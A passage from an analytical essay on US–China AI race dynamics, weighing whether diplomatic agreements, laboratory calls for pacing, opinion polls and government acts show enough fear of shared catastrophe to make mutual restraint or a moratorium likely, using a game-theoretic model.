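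The two governments have still agreed on a few things. In September they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the White House and Chinese State Council descriptions of both, which are almost identical. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI.

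These steps suggest some fear of a shared accident, but that accident could be a war started by a false alarm, which governments had reason to fear long before AI. Both sides also give up little by taking these steps, since a hotline doesn't slow AI development. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. A hotline and shared tests might raise each side's trust in the other, but a government could want both while intending to win the AI race.

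US domestic policy shows little sign of greater fear. The White House accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In December 2025, Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He spoke more favorably about guardrails when asked about working with Democrats, days after his party lost both houses of Congress, so politics explains those remarks at least as well as fear does.

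Xi has spoken more directly about losing control, which is the danger in the race models. He told Trump that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, as reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But cooperation also suits a country that is behind. In July, Xi urged countries to use open-source AI and said that no single country should develop AI alone. Open-source AI and joint development would both help narrow an American lead.

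*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. It describes the race as a narrative that has taken hold in the United States, where a congressional commission proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project in 2024. Trump, by contrast, calls Xi "all-in". If the paper is right, the reason for China's restraint matters, because a government that fears disaster may keep holding back as AI improves, while one that sees little to gain from superintelligence (a low G) could start racing as soon as it saw more to gain.

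### What the laboratories' conduct shows

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that the heads of several rival companies, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, supported Dario Amodei's call for pacing the frontier, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The paper also reports critics' warning that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

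A call for everyone to slow down is more informative than a general expression of fear, because it concerns the case in which rivals also hold back. An executive who makes one is claiming to be in an assurance game, in which each company prefers to hold back if its rivals do. But a common limit could also protect the company's profits by keeping out new competitors, and supporting it requires no sacrifice until it takes effect. Signatories of the scientists' letter who don't work for a leading company have no such profits to protect, though they also have no say in how fast the companies go.

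A company makes a sacrifice when it stops a training run or withholds a model, so doing either is stronger evidence of fear than a speech is. But it is hard to know what the company fears. It may be worried about extinction, a lawsuit, another security breach or a new law. The last three are largely private risks, which fall on the company that causes the trouble.

Pausing alone protects a company from private risks, such as lawsuits over its next model, but does little against shared risks, because a rival's system can still destroy it. A unilateral pause is therefore easier to explain by concern about liability or security than by fear of a shared disaster, unless the company believes its own system is a large part of the danger. A pause that depends on rivals pausing too would be stronger evidence that the company fears a shared disaster.

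### Does rising concern bring a moratorium closer?

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. They first cite a 2023 letter in which more than 30,000 people called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and a statement from the same year in which hundreds of researchers and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In one poll that year, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. In another, 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. By 2025, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

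These figures show widespread concern, but they don't show an increase, since each poll asked a different question. They are also a poor measure of the size of the feared loss, because somebody can be somewhat concerned about a 1% risk, and a person who supports a pause may be worried about jobs.

The polls don't measure C, the harm from disaster in the model, but a higher feared probability of disaster would also favor mutual restraint. By the model's formulas, if equal rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 both came to believe that racing at the same speed carries a 30% risk instead of 15%, mutual pausing would become stable at C = 0.29 instead of 1.59. Mutual racing would stop being stable at C = 3.1 instead of 8.86.

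The larger gap in the argument is that polls measure the public's fears, but governments decide whether to race. Voters' fears affect that decision only if leaders share them or expect to lose office by ignoring them. American polls also do not measure the Chinese government's beliefs, and a mutual pause needs both governments. In the model, China has the higher threshold if the United States is ahead.

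Roussel and colleagues also cite government acts. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the federal government. The next month, 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park that raised concerns about catastrophic risks, and several governments later founded AI safety institutes. These acts are better evidence than polls, but none of them limits how fast anyone develops AI, and an institute that tests models is also useful to a government that wants to win the AI race. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the trend that looked steady in 2024 depended partly on who was president.

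In an assurance game, rivals who fear disaster still race when each expects the other to continue. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, for example, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI and kept building. Heavy investment by the major powers could therefore mean either that they fear disaster too little to want mutual restraint, or that they want it but don't trust each other.

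A conditional offer would help to tell these apart. A government that offered to slow down if its rival did, and accepted inspectors, would show what it prefers when its rival holds back. It might be bluffing if it expected a refusal, so the rival's acceptance would be the better test. The September dialogue and the Shenzhen agreement contain no such offer.
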